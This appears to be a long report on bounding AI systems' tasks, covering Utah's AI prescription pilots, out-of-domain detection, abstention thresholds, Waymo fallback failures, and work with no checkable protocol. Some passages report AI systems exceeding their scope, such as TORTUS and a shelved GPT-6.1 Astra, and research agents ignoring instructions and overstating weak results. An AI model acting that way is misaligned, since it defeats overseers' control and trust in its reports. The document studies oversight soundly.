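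The comparison has limits, some of which the office acknowledges. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The missing information also matters most in treating long-term conditions, which is Doctronic's main purpose. An emergency refill covers a gap, whereas Doctronic offers a regular way to renew prescriptions.

An ordinary renewal request also usually goes back to the practice that prescribed the drug, where someone may notice that the patient is overdue for a visit. Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber. It leaves patients to tell their doctors and sends its refill data to Surescripts, where connected record systems can retrieve it (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

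The office admits that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. Researchers could compare the two routes by following similar patients through each and counting missed doses, adverse reactions and late changes of treatment. The pilot's reports instead compare the software with physicians who read its interviews.

### Permission and liability

Utah permits AI prescribing through a contract with Doctronic rather than a change in its law. The licensing division agrees not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice, telehealth and unprofessional conduct as long as Doctronic keeps to the contract's terms. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), by the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello, describes this as a conditional promise. Either the office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

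The state cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore relies on the FDA's current position, which could change, rather than on an authorisation with stated conditions like the one for IDx-DR.

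Each renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes as an accountable practitioner. The office says the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched", but in the contract the licensing division gives up some of its power to discipline them. A physician can still be sued over a renewal, but is protected from certain disciplinary action if they relied on the software, served only as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient.

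Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, though the company tried to limit it in its terms of service. They said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the office called for removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The FAQ now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must insure themselves against their AI's errors or set aside their own funds to cover them.

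Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Insurance can pay a claim, but it does not determine who is at fault. Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether a company behind such software is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor normally would be, mostly because no one has yet brought the question to them. A patient could sue the company, the named physician or both, and each might blame the other.

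### Supervising software like a nurse practitioner

One proposal introduced earlier is to supervise AI as some American states supervise nurse practitioners, through a written protocol with a physician in the same practice and specialty. Utah's AI office is considering a similar model, called "collaborative practice" in its slides, in which AI works with a physician who oversees it. Another model would license AI somewhat like a physician, after training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors. Other options in the slides are to rely on clinical trials or to monitor the software throughout its life.

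Doctronic's pilot already has a written protocol and a named physician, but the link between them is looser than in the nurse practitioner proposal. The physician does not have to work at the patient's usual practice or specialise in the condition. The contract also does not limit how many renewals can be issued under one physician's name. A physician responsible for 10,000 renewals a month could not know the cases as well as a doctor might know one nurse practitioner's patients.

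A workable arrangement would name a physician with the authority to switch off the software for a particular drug, and limit how many cases that physician oversees. It would also specify the software version, because an update can suddenly change how the software makes decisions. The state would then need its full power to discipline the physician for poor supervision, which the present contract partly suspends.

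### Later pilots and present status

Utah has since approved other companies. Legion Health has a similar 12-month pilot for refilling existing prescriptions, with physicians reviewing each renewal in the first phase. In October 2026, the state announced three more agreements, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will also refill prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises, and Nolla Health will treat mild to moderate acne.

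Nolla's software may write first prescriptions, but only for eight medicines that patients apply to the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, a physician will review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued. The company will then check at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

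The state has also published firmer thresholds for this kind of pilot. Before physicians stop approving each prescription, they must agree with the software at least 95 per cent of the time, and the software must not have missed any *hard stop*, a fixed rule that blocks a case, for example when the patient is pregnant. A severe adverse event returns the software to full review. The 95 per cent threshold needs a precise definition of agreement, because Doctronic's software would have failed it in May on the first physicians' figure of 91 per cent but passed on the figure of 97 per cent after the second review.

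State and company officials signed Doctronic's contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, more than two months before the public launch, so its 12-month term ran to 24 October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the FAQ mentions up to two. According to the FAQ, the office must decide whether to extend the contract, which does not renew automatically. HealthDay reported in early November that the state had kept the programme, but did not mention an extension.

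Physicians were still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. If that is right, the pilot spent its first year in phase one and produced no evidence about how the software performs unsupervised.

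## Detecting when the system leaves its boundary

Tests before release cover only the cases that somebody thought to collect. After release, customers will submit disputes that nobody foresaw, and the agent may decide some that it should have escalated. The bank has three main ways to catch such cases as they arrive. It can check recorded facts, measure how unfamiliar an input is, or have the agent hand over whatever it is unsure about.

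### Checks on recorded facts

The refund agent's entry check compares each attribute with a value in the bank's records. Such checks are quick and take little compute, and an auditor can verify the reason for every escalation. They fail when a record is wrong, or when a dispute is unusual in a way that the ODD doesn't list.

Detecting a boundary is also useless if the system carries on anyway. In May 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one failed to stop for a flooded road, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but on faster roads they might only slow down.

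Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones 13 times that April and May, based on dates and counts in The Washington Times (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that either failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. Responding to a departure from the ODD should therefore take priority over the system's other goals. In the refund procedure, one forbidden value sends the dispute to an officer, even if the fee rules would allow a refund.

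An operator can also narrow the ODD while engineers work on a repair. After the flood, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA (2026). It stopped driving on all US freeways in November 2026, after California barred its cars from freeways in the state, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

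### Unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how closely each input resembles the development data, and the operator escalates inputs with low scores. It might flag a message in Portuguese even if the ODD doesn't mention language. BoneXpert similarly rejects bones that look unlike those in its training data.

Christensen and colleagues derive an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded conditions using a score that could also detect when the system leaves its ODD during operation. They left out detectors based on neural networks because such a detector would need its own training, safety evidence and even ODD.

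Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so most alarms may be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 disputes are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 ordinary disputes, so 72 per cent of its alarms are false. It also misses cases that look ordinary, such as a $30 fee dispute sent in a normal message by a thief who has taken over the account.

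### Low confidence

*Abstention* means declining to decide a case, usually because the system's confidence is below a threshold. It works well for borderline cases of a familiar kind, such as a blurred photograph or a message that could refer to either of two fees.

Confidence scores work less well for unfamiliar cases, because a system can be confident and wrong. A program that sorts messages into three types of fee typically divides 100 per cent of its confidence among those three. A complaint about a late mortgage payment fits none of them, but the program may still give "late-payment fee" a score of 99 per cent because the other two fit even worse. Developers can add a fourth option, "none of these", but the program learns when to use it only from the examples they supply.

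An operator can ask a language model how sure it is, or have it answer several times and escalate if the answers differ. Neither method reliably catches a mistake that the model makes every time. The agents in SOP-Bench rarely detected their own failures.

Recent evidence on whether language models recognise requests outside their remit is mixed. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, the best setup refused all 86 requests it should have refused, but with so few requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3.4 per cent. Those requests also broke conditions stated in the rules, so the result may not apply to requests the rules don't mention. In the UK's AI Airlock, TORTUS went beyond its purpose in some clinical notes even with its safety controls switched on.

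Hsu and colleagues would include this ability in what a bank must prove. In their scheme, an agent that receives a request outside its domain must halt, refuse or escalate. If the agent proceeds, the bank's claim about it fails. They propose tests for this but report no results.

### Coverage and selective risk

A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage, because the system escalates more cases. In return, it should lower the *selective risk*, which is the number of errors among the cases the system decides, divided by the number of those cases. Two settings of the refund agent might give these results on the same 1,000 disputes:

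| Threshold | Decided | Errors | Selective risk | 95% upper bound | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 200 |
| Stricter | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.8% | 400 |

The stricter setting appears to cut the risk by two-thirds, but the upper bounds are much closer together because both settings produced so few errors. The bank would need a larger test to be sure of the difference.

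As with the chest X-ray thresholds, the cases that the two settings handle differently matter most. At the looser setting, the system decides 200 disputes that it would escalate at the stricter one, and it gets three of them (1.5 per cent) wrong. Escalating those disputes reduces errors only if officers get fewer than three wrong. If officers get two wrong (1 per cent), the bank doubles its escalations to prevent one error in every 1,000 disputes.

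The number of officers limits how strict the threshold can be. With 20 working days in a month, 200 escalations at the looser threshold are 10 a day, and 400 at the stricter one are 20 a day. Suppose the officers can answer 21 a day. In the simplest queueing model, in which disputes arrive at random and take varying times to resolve, the average time to an answer at the looser threshold is 1/(21 − 10) of a day, or about 44 minutes of an eight-hour day. At the stricter threshold, it is 1/(21 − 20), or a full working day. If escalations rise to 25 a day, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts.

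### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

*Conformal methods* use past cases to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Christensen and colleagues use one for their ODD score. The operator decides what share of acceptable cases it is willing to exclude by mistake, say 5 per cent. For that share, the bank could score 999 past disputes that officers had confirmed were inside the ODD and use the 50th lowest score as the threshold. A new dispute of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent, chance of falling below the threshold.

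This guarantee holds even if the score is a poor measure of familiarity, but it limits only false escalations, not the number of out-of-domain disputes that pass. A useless score would still escalate 5 per cent of in-domain disputes and let through most out-of-domain ones.

A related method limits the share of all disputes that end in an unreviewed error. For each threshold, the bank counts the errors the agent would have made in *n* past disputes, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1. It then chooses the loosest threshold whose result is within its limit. In the example, the looser setting gives 5/1,001, just under 0.5 per cent, so a bank with a limit of 0.5 per cent can use it. A bank with a limit of 0.2 per cent needs the stricter setting, which gives 2/1,001, just under 0.2 per cent.

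Both methods assume that past and future cases come from the same pool in random order. A new fee or a different mix of customers breaks that assumption, so the guarantee can fail when the bank most needs it.

The guarantees also hold only on average. If a tenth of disputes came from joint account holders, the bank could exclude 5 per cent of good disputes overall but 2 per cent of those from sole holders and 32 per cent of those from joint holders. It can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each group, if it has enough past disputes from each.

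### When stopping is not safe

A system that escalates a case needs a safe fallback until somebody answers. A driverless car usually stops, which protects its passengers but can endanger other people.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion. According to Fortune (2025), some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

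*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the fullest figures, some of them from Waymo. The 829 Waymo cars operating in the area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of these cases, but somebody may have had to retrieve it in as many as 64. One disabled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers rang Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency cautions that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

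Each request for help was a sensible precaution, but the power outage caused many of them at once. Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This reduces the remote workers' load, but the cars now make those decisions unsupervised. Whether that is safe depends partly on how often the workers had been correcting the cars, a figure Waymo did not give in its account.

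A quick answer may also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

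The standard definition of a minimal risk condition concerns the risk of a crash, but a stopped car can do harm without being in a crash. In March 2026, a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waiting can also drain the battery a car needs to move again. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. That month, the US road safety regulator identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026).

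California's new rules require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Texas will require emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). San Francisco wants companies to test such plans with the city and update them as fleets grow.

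Kang and colleagues propose that operators practise reversing the actions of AI agents that defend computer networks. If a rehearsal failed or took too long, the agent would lose its authority to act until a new rehearsal succeeded. Operators would also need at least two independent ways to halt the agent, in case an attack or a fault disabled one.

The refund agent's fallback, which leaves each dispute for an officer, works for a short outage. But if the records were offline for three days, about 100 disputes would reach the officers at once. The team can answer 21 a day, so this would add nearly five days' work to its normal load. The bank could instead have the agent retry those disputes when the records return, and promise an officer's reply only if the retry fails.

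### Slower departures

Some departures develop over months without any single case looking wrong. If the bank starts offering student accounts, the agent may receive more disputes from people who describe their problems in unfamiliar ways. The bank can detect this by comparing each month's disputes with the ones it used to test the agent. A change in the right answer is harder to detect. If the bank extends its grace period for late payments from two days to five, the disputes will look the same, but the agent will wrongly refuse some of them until somebody updates the procedure.

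Staff may also begin to use a system for a related task outside its boundary. Thodberg and colleagues note that BoneXpert's licence forbids using it to assess the age of asylum seekers. A healthy child's skeleton may be more or less mature than is typical for their age, so an error could affect an asylum claim. No check on the image could detect this use, because the X-ray may look the same as one from a child with a growth problem. The operator has to control who may submit images and ask them to record the reason for each one.

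Updates can also invalidate earlier tests. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. The change created a fault in existing features that keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The software sometimes classified cars waiting for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

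According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo decided on a software fix 38 days later and had installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after the installation. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix could not have prevented every violation, because in the January case a remote worker gave the wrong answer.

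Hsu and colleagues propose that each agent's profile should list the changes that cancel its earlier assurance. These include a new use, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control, and any change to the model that could alter tested behaviour. They also suggest a stricter alternative, where the assurance expires after a set number of days unless somebody renews it with fresh evidence. This would help with unreported changes.

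### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices need to update their software, but a full regulatory submission for every significant change would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve certain changes before the maker develops them. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* with three parts:

1. **The modifications.** The maker describes each planned change, such as retraining a retinal reader to accept images from a second camera.
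2. **The protocol.** It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version against stated criteria, and release it.
3. **The impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce a listed change without another submission, provided the change passes the plan's tests. The device must keep its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan normally needs a new submission. IDx-DR's first authorisation, by contrast, approved no significant change in advance.

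A plan can cover only changes that the maker foresees, and its tests may miss side effects. Tests of only Waymo's new prediction method might have shown an improvement while missing the problem with school buses. The protocol should therefore require repeating the tests for the whole task boundary, including parts that nobody meant to change.

The bank could write a similar plan for its refund agent. It might let engineers add a code for an existing fee type after boundary-value tests, or install a new version of the language model after repeating every release test with fresh disputes. Raising the $50 limit, accepting business accounts or giving the agent another tool would need a new safety case.

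### Indicators for the refund agent

The bank must now decide which signs of trouble to watch for and how to respond to each. If the agent receives about 230 disputes a week and normally escalates 30 per cent, it escalates about 69. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 90 or below 48, which are about three standard deviations from the average.

Each week the bank also submits 20 out-of-domain disputes from test accounts. If a fault let through a tenth of them, these tests would have an 88 per cent chance of revealing it in the first week. Each month, officers independently decide 50 of the agent's cases, chosen at random. Like the sampled physician reviews in Utah, such a small sample will miss rare errors, so finding even one error is important.

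| Indicator | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly escalations | More than 90 | Sort them by reason and look for a data fault or a new kind of dispute |
| Weekly escalations | Fewer than 48 | Stop payments until an engineer confirms that the entry check is running |
| Oldest unanswered escalation | More than two working days | Assign more officers, and leave the threshold unchanged |
| Out-of-domain test disputes | The agent decides any of them | Stop the agent and send all disputes to officers until it passes new tests |
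| Monthly sample of 50 | One error | Check another 200 decisions |
| Monthly sample of 50 | Two or more errors | Restore review of every refund and refusal |
| Mix of fee types and customers | Any share moves by more than five percentage points from the test sample | Recalculate the error rate and reset the confidence threshold with recent disputes |
| Source of disputes | Any department or channel that the ODD does not name | Block it until the bank has tested and approved that use |
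| Model, instructions, tools or permissions | Any change outside the approved plan | Restore the previous version, or review every case until tests are complete |

The third row matters most on a busy day, when a manager could clear the queue by lowering the confidence threshold. That would let the agent decide the disputes with the lowest confidence scores, at a time when something unusual may be causing those disputes. The bank should let the officer on duty stop the agent at once, but require a compliance officer who is not responsible for the queue to approve any lower threshold.

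## Tasks that have no fixed, checkable protocol

The bank can write a refund procedure because a few recorded facts and three fee rules settle most disputes. Much professional work has no such list of facts and rules. When a patient tells a family doctor that she is always tired, a client asks a lawyer whether to sue a business partner, or an engineer decides whether repairs to a cracked beam can wait until spring, part of the expert's job is to work out which facts matter. Psychotherapy and open-ended research are similar. All these kinds of work fail at least one of the tests for a suitable task.

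They resist a boundary for four separate reasons. Better AI may remove some of these obstacles but not others.

### Conditions that nobody can list in advance

Tiredness can come from anaemia, depression, a new baby or cancer, and each possibility makes different questions relevant. The doctor discovers some of these questions during the conversation. For example, malaria becomes relevant if the patient mentions a recent holiday in West Africa, but doctors wouldn't ask every tired patient about it. The system can't check whether a patient is inside its ODD before starting, because it would have to conduct much of the consultation to find out.

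Symptom-based rules, like those in nuclear plants, help with obvious dangers. A clinic could tell its system to send anyone with chest pain to a doctor, whatever the cause. Most patients have no such symptom, so the rule doesn't cover them.

More data and better models help considerably with this problem. A language model can ask about travel without a table that has a row for malaria. Testers can also estimate its overall error rate by sampling real consultations, without listing every condition, though someone would have to recognise the errors.

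### Words with disputed edges

An author can avoid a long list by using a general word such as "routine" or "urgent". In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the drawback with a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Cases in the penumbra can't be settled with a dictionary, so whoever applies the rule has to choose, usually by asking what the rule is for.

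Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, replied that a rule's purpose matters even when the word clearly applies. He imagined residents who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule may not have meant to keep out memorials.

The bank defined "routine" by naming three types of fee. A law firm that wants an AI system to answer "simple tenancy questions" could likewise list the questions, but it would then have to decide whether a man who pays his cousin for a spare room is a tenant. Any definition it wrote would contain more words whose meaning is unclear in some cases. A therapy service that excludes clients "at risk of self-harm" has a harder problem, because a client who says she would like to sleep for a year may be exhausted or suicidal.

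Data can show how experts usually apply a word. A model trained on thousands of their decisions might predict the next one better than a new employee could. But when experts disagree about a case, more examples only show that they disagree, and someone with authority still has to decide. The model may be more useful for flagging such cases. If several lawyers label the same questions separately, it can learn which kinds they tend to disagree on and escalate those.

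### Knowledge that written procedures omit

Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, which is what a procedure describes, from *work as done*, which is what staff do. The University of York guidance on operating environments applies the distinction to an autonomous infusion pump, a machine that gives drugs through a vein. The pump still has to work with a nurse when a patient deteriorates unexpectedly. The guidance suggests studying such work with the functional resonance analysis method, in which analysts divide the work into functions, ask how each one varies from day to day, and look for ways ordinary variations could combine to cause harm.

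Clinical practice can differ widely from prescriptions and policies. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (2018), Lyons, Furniss and colleagues had trained observers compare 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts with the prescriptions and local policies. They found minor or intentional departures in 53.0 per cent of infusions and errors in 11.5 per cent. Only 1.1 per cent had an error that could have harmed the patient.

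Many of the departures from policy were missing labels, which a machine could easily have supplied. In others, staff kept treatment in line with the patient's needs by adjusting the flow without a new prescription, or by following a changed order that nobody had recorded correctly. A pump set to the written order would have given those patients the wrong rate. Departures were also a poor guide to danger. The share of infusions with a departure ranged from 13.5 per cent at one trust to 100 per cent at another, with no sign that trusts with more departures had more errors.

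Unwritten knowledge can mislead too. In one case, doctors prescribed an antibiotic to be given over three hours because the patient's kidneys were working poorly. The nurses, who had not read the reason in the patient's notes, assumed this was a mistake and gave the drug in the usual three to five minutes. A system that followed the prescription as written would have done better.

Hospitals had already tried automatic limits with "smart" pumps, which compare the programmed rate with preset limits for the drug. But Lyons and colleagues found errors in 10.3 per cent of infusions given with these pumps and 10.8 per cent of those given without them. A preset limit can catch an extreme rate but not a change that a doctor made to the order in conversation.

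When a task has no fixed protocol but the work leaves records, a model can learn from those examples, much as an apprentice does. It cannot learn from a spoken order that nobody recorded, and it may copy bad habits, such as "correcting" unusual prescriptions. Learned behavior is also harder to approve. A compliance officer can read and approve the bank's two-day threshold for late payments, but cannot approve a pattern that exists only in a model's learned parameters.

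### Results that nobody can check independently

A client who settles a lawsuit never learns how the trial would have gone, and an engineer who replaces a cracked beam never learns whether the old one would have held. In psychotherapy, a client may feel worse for a month either because the treatment is failing or because the client and therapist have reached a painful subject.

Researchers can randomly assign clients to two kinds of therapy and compare their average symptoms a year later. The result would show which kind works better overall, but not whether a particular reply in a session was right. Specialists review individual cases, so an average can justify removing that review only if people accept that they will never identify some of the errors.

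The usual standard for research is the opinion of other researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. These figures are compatible because the conference rejects most papers. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and only 125 papers are accepted by both, the committees disagree on 250 papers, a quarter of the total.

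A more capable model cannot make up for the lack of an agreed standard. It may write a paper that more reviewers like, but because reviewers disagree, their approval is still limited evidence that the paper is good. Of the four obstacles, this one is the least likely to disappear as AI improves.

### Agents attempting open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tried to get a better judgement than a conference provides. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent, and had the papers' authors grade the results. Those authors had spent months on the questions, and the agents couldn't find the answers online. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing credit, and web access.

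The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed lines of research close to the authors' own but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. This suggests that the lack of an independent standard is a matter of degree. Reviewers may disagree about which good papers to accept but still recognise a bad one, so a review step could block clear failures even if it cannot confirm that the work is good.

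Some of the failures involved rules that a program could have enforced. The agents ignored limits on the paper's length and instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. Software can reject a paper that is too long and keep an agent exploring for two days, but it cannot ensure that the agent explores anything worthwhile.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were grading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach. In an essay on the study, AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that its writers are known for a particular position on how fast AI will improve itself. It also acknowledges that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early ideas. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better,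 because poor judgement about when to start again looks like a weakness of the agents rather than a permanent feature of research.

### Splitting off the checkable parts

If agents can do the engineering in a research project but can't choose its direction, an organisation can give them only the engineering. A researcher would decide what to test, and the agent would write the code and run the experiments. A law firm could have software calculate filing deadlines and confirm that every cited case exists, while a lawyer advises on whether to sue.

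The time agents save on a project depends on how much of the work they don't speed up. Suppose engineering takes 60 per cent of a project's time and agents do it a hundred times faster. The project still takes 40.6 per cent of its former time, so it is only about two and a half times faster. AI as Normal Technology uses the same principle, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that slow steps could hold back AI research even if others become almost instant.

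Dividing a task into checkable parts may also produce a bad result even when each part is done correctly. Suppose an elderly patient has five diseases, and a separate program recommends the guideline treatment for each. Every recommendation passes its check, but the patient goes home with fourteen tablets a day and stops taking all of them. Somebody has to be responsible for the combined plan, and checking it takes the same broad judgement that dividing the task was supposed to avoid. The person who divided the task may also have left out a part, and checking the other parts would not reveal the omission.

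### Limiting actions instead of steps

A boundary can also leave the method open and restrict what the system is able to do. An engineering agent might analyse a chemical plant by any method but have no access to the valves. Its developers then have to foresee only which actions could do harm, not how the agent will reason.

Zheng and colleagues expect that once people stop supervising an agent's steps, failures will come more often from mistakes in its design or specification than from poor execution. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to minimise a pump's energy use and forbid it to exceed a pressure limit. If the engineer forgets to set a minimum flow, the agent could send too little coolant to the next machine without breaking a rule.

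Limiting the actions an AI system can take works worst when the harm comes through words. An AI legal assistant that cannot file documents can still tell a client that a deadline is next month when it is tomorrow. In psychotherapy, almost everything the system does is send messages, so restricting its other actions removes little of the risk.

The limits also need enforcement outside the model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

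### Checking the product instead of the process

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in the proof language Lean, and a small program then verifies every inference. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a student or an AI system that tried a million wrong approaches first. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unpublished model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

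Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, if a faulty definition describes a kind of number that cannot exist, any claim about "all" such numbers is true because there are no exceptions, and Lean will accept a proof of it. An expert therefore still has to read the definitions and the theorem, though not the proof, which may be hundreds of times longer, and judge whether the result is new or interesting. The manuscripts without formal proofs lack even Lean's check, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* notes OpenAI's warning that they may contain errors.

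Few results of specialist work can be checked completely. A separate program can recalculate whether a bridge design will carry a given load, but an engineer has to choose the load, perhaps by estimating how heavy lorries will be in thirty years. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis of cancer, but no single test can confirm a doctor's conclusion that a tired patient has nothing seriously wrong.

Checking the parts of a product separately can also miss problems in how they work together. Every component of a bridge may pass its own test while the whole bridge sways in the wind, and the tests will miss this unless someone thought to check for it. Lean avoids this problem within a proof because it verifies both the parts and how they connect.

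### Delegating case by case

Some tasks include cases that are easy to settle, even though no protocol covers the whole task. Jia and colleagues propose sorting cases into three groups. In the first, the AI decides alone. In the second, a clinician decides without seeing any AI prediction. In the third, a clinician decides after seeing the AI's prediction and reasons.

Earlier schemes sorted cases mainly by the AI's confidence. One improved the detection of disease by 2.6 per cent and the correct clearing of healthy patients by 1.0 per cent, compared with radiologists working unaided. Jia and colleagues object that a confident prediction may still concern a decision too serious to leave to software. Their criteria add the type of task, the patient's history, the importance of the decision, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians. For example, pathologists often misidentify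 one kind of bowel polyp, so the AI's opinion could be especially useful there.

Nobody reviews the cases that the AI decides alone, so the sorting rule has to be right about them. The rule is itself a written procedure, and it needs revising whenever the AI changes. It works best when cases can be sorted by something simple, such as the type of tissue on a slide. In a general consultation, the doctor often learns only at the end that the case was straightforward. A clinic could still delegate visits it can identify beforehand, such as travel vaccinations, but this would automate only those visits, not general consultation.

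Sorting can also split up one patient's care. If the AI reports one biopsy as normal and a pathologist reads another from the same person a month later, each decision may be reasonable. But unless someone compares the two results, a disease that they suggest together may go unnoticed.

### The case for licensing by competence

Doctors also work without a complete protocol. They train for years, pass examinations and practise under supervision before a state licenses them to use their judgement in cases that no protocol covers. A sufficiently capable AI system might earn permission in the same way.

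*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that the FDA's rules for medical software suit narrow tasks better than generative AI, and proposes licensing AI systems instead. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the proposal with the rules for human clinicians. An AI system would pass tests of defined skills and then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited centre. Its licence would state what it may do, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital would decide which of the licensed functions to allow, and the system would take updated tests every year. A board could require changes, put the system on probation or revoke its licence.

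The idea has several versions. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* describes a proposal by Patel and Blumenthal, who also want oversight modelled on doctors' training and careers, though not an exact copy of physician certification. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft law for US states, would license services according to whether they inform or act autonomously, and would forbid states to use the rules to protect human practitioners' income.

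Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more demanding scheme in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how it might work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then review a set number of its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe, and would expire after a year or two. Bergman argues that making existing doctors faster cannot close a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, so some systems will have to work with little or no supervision.

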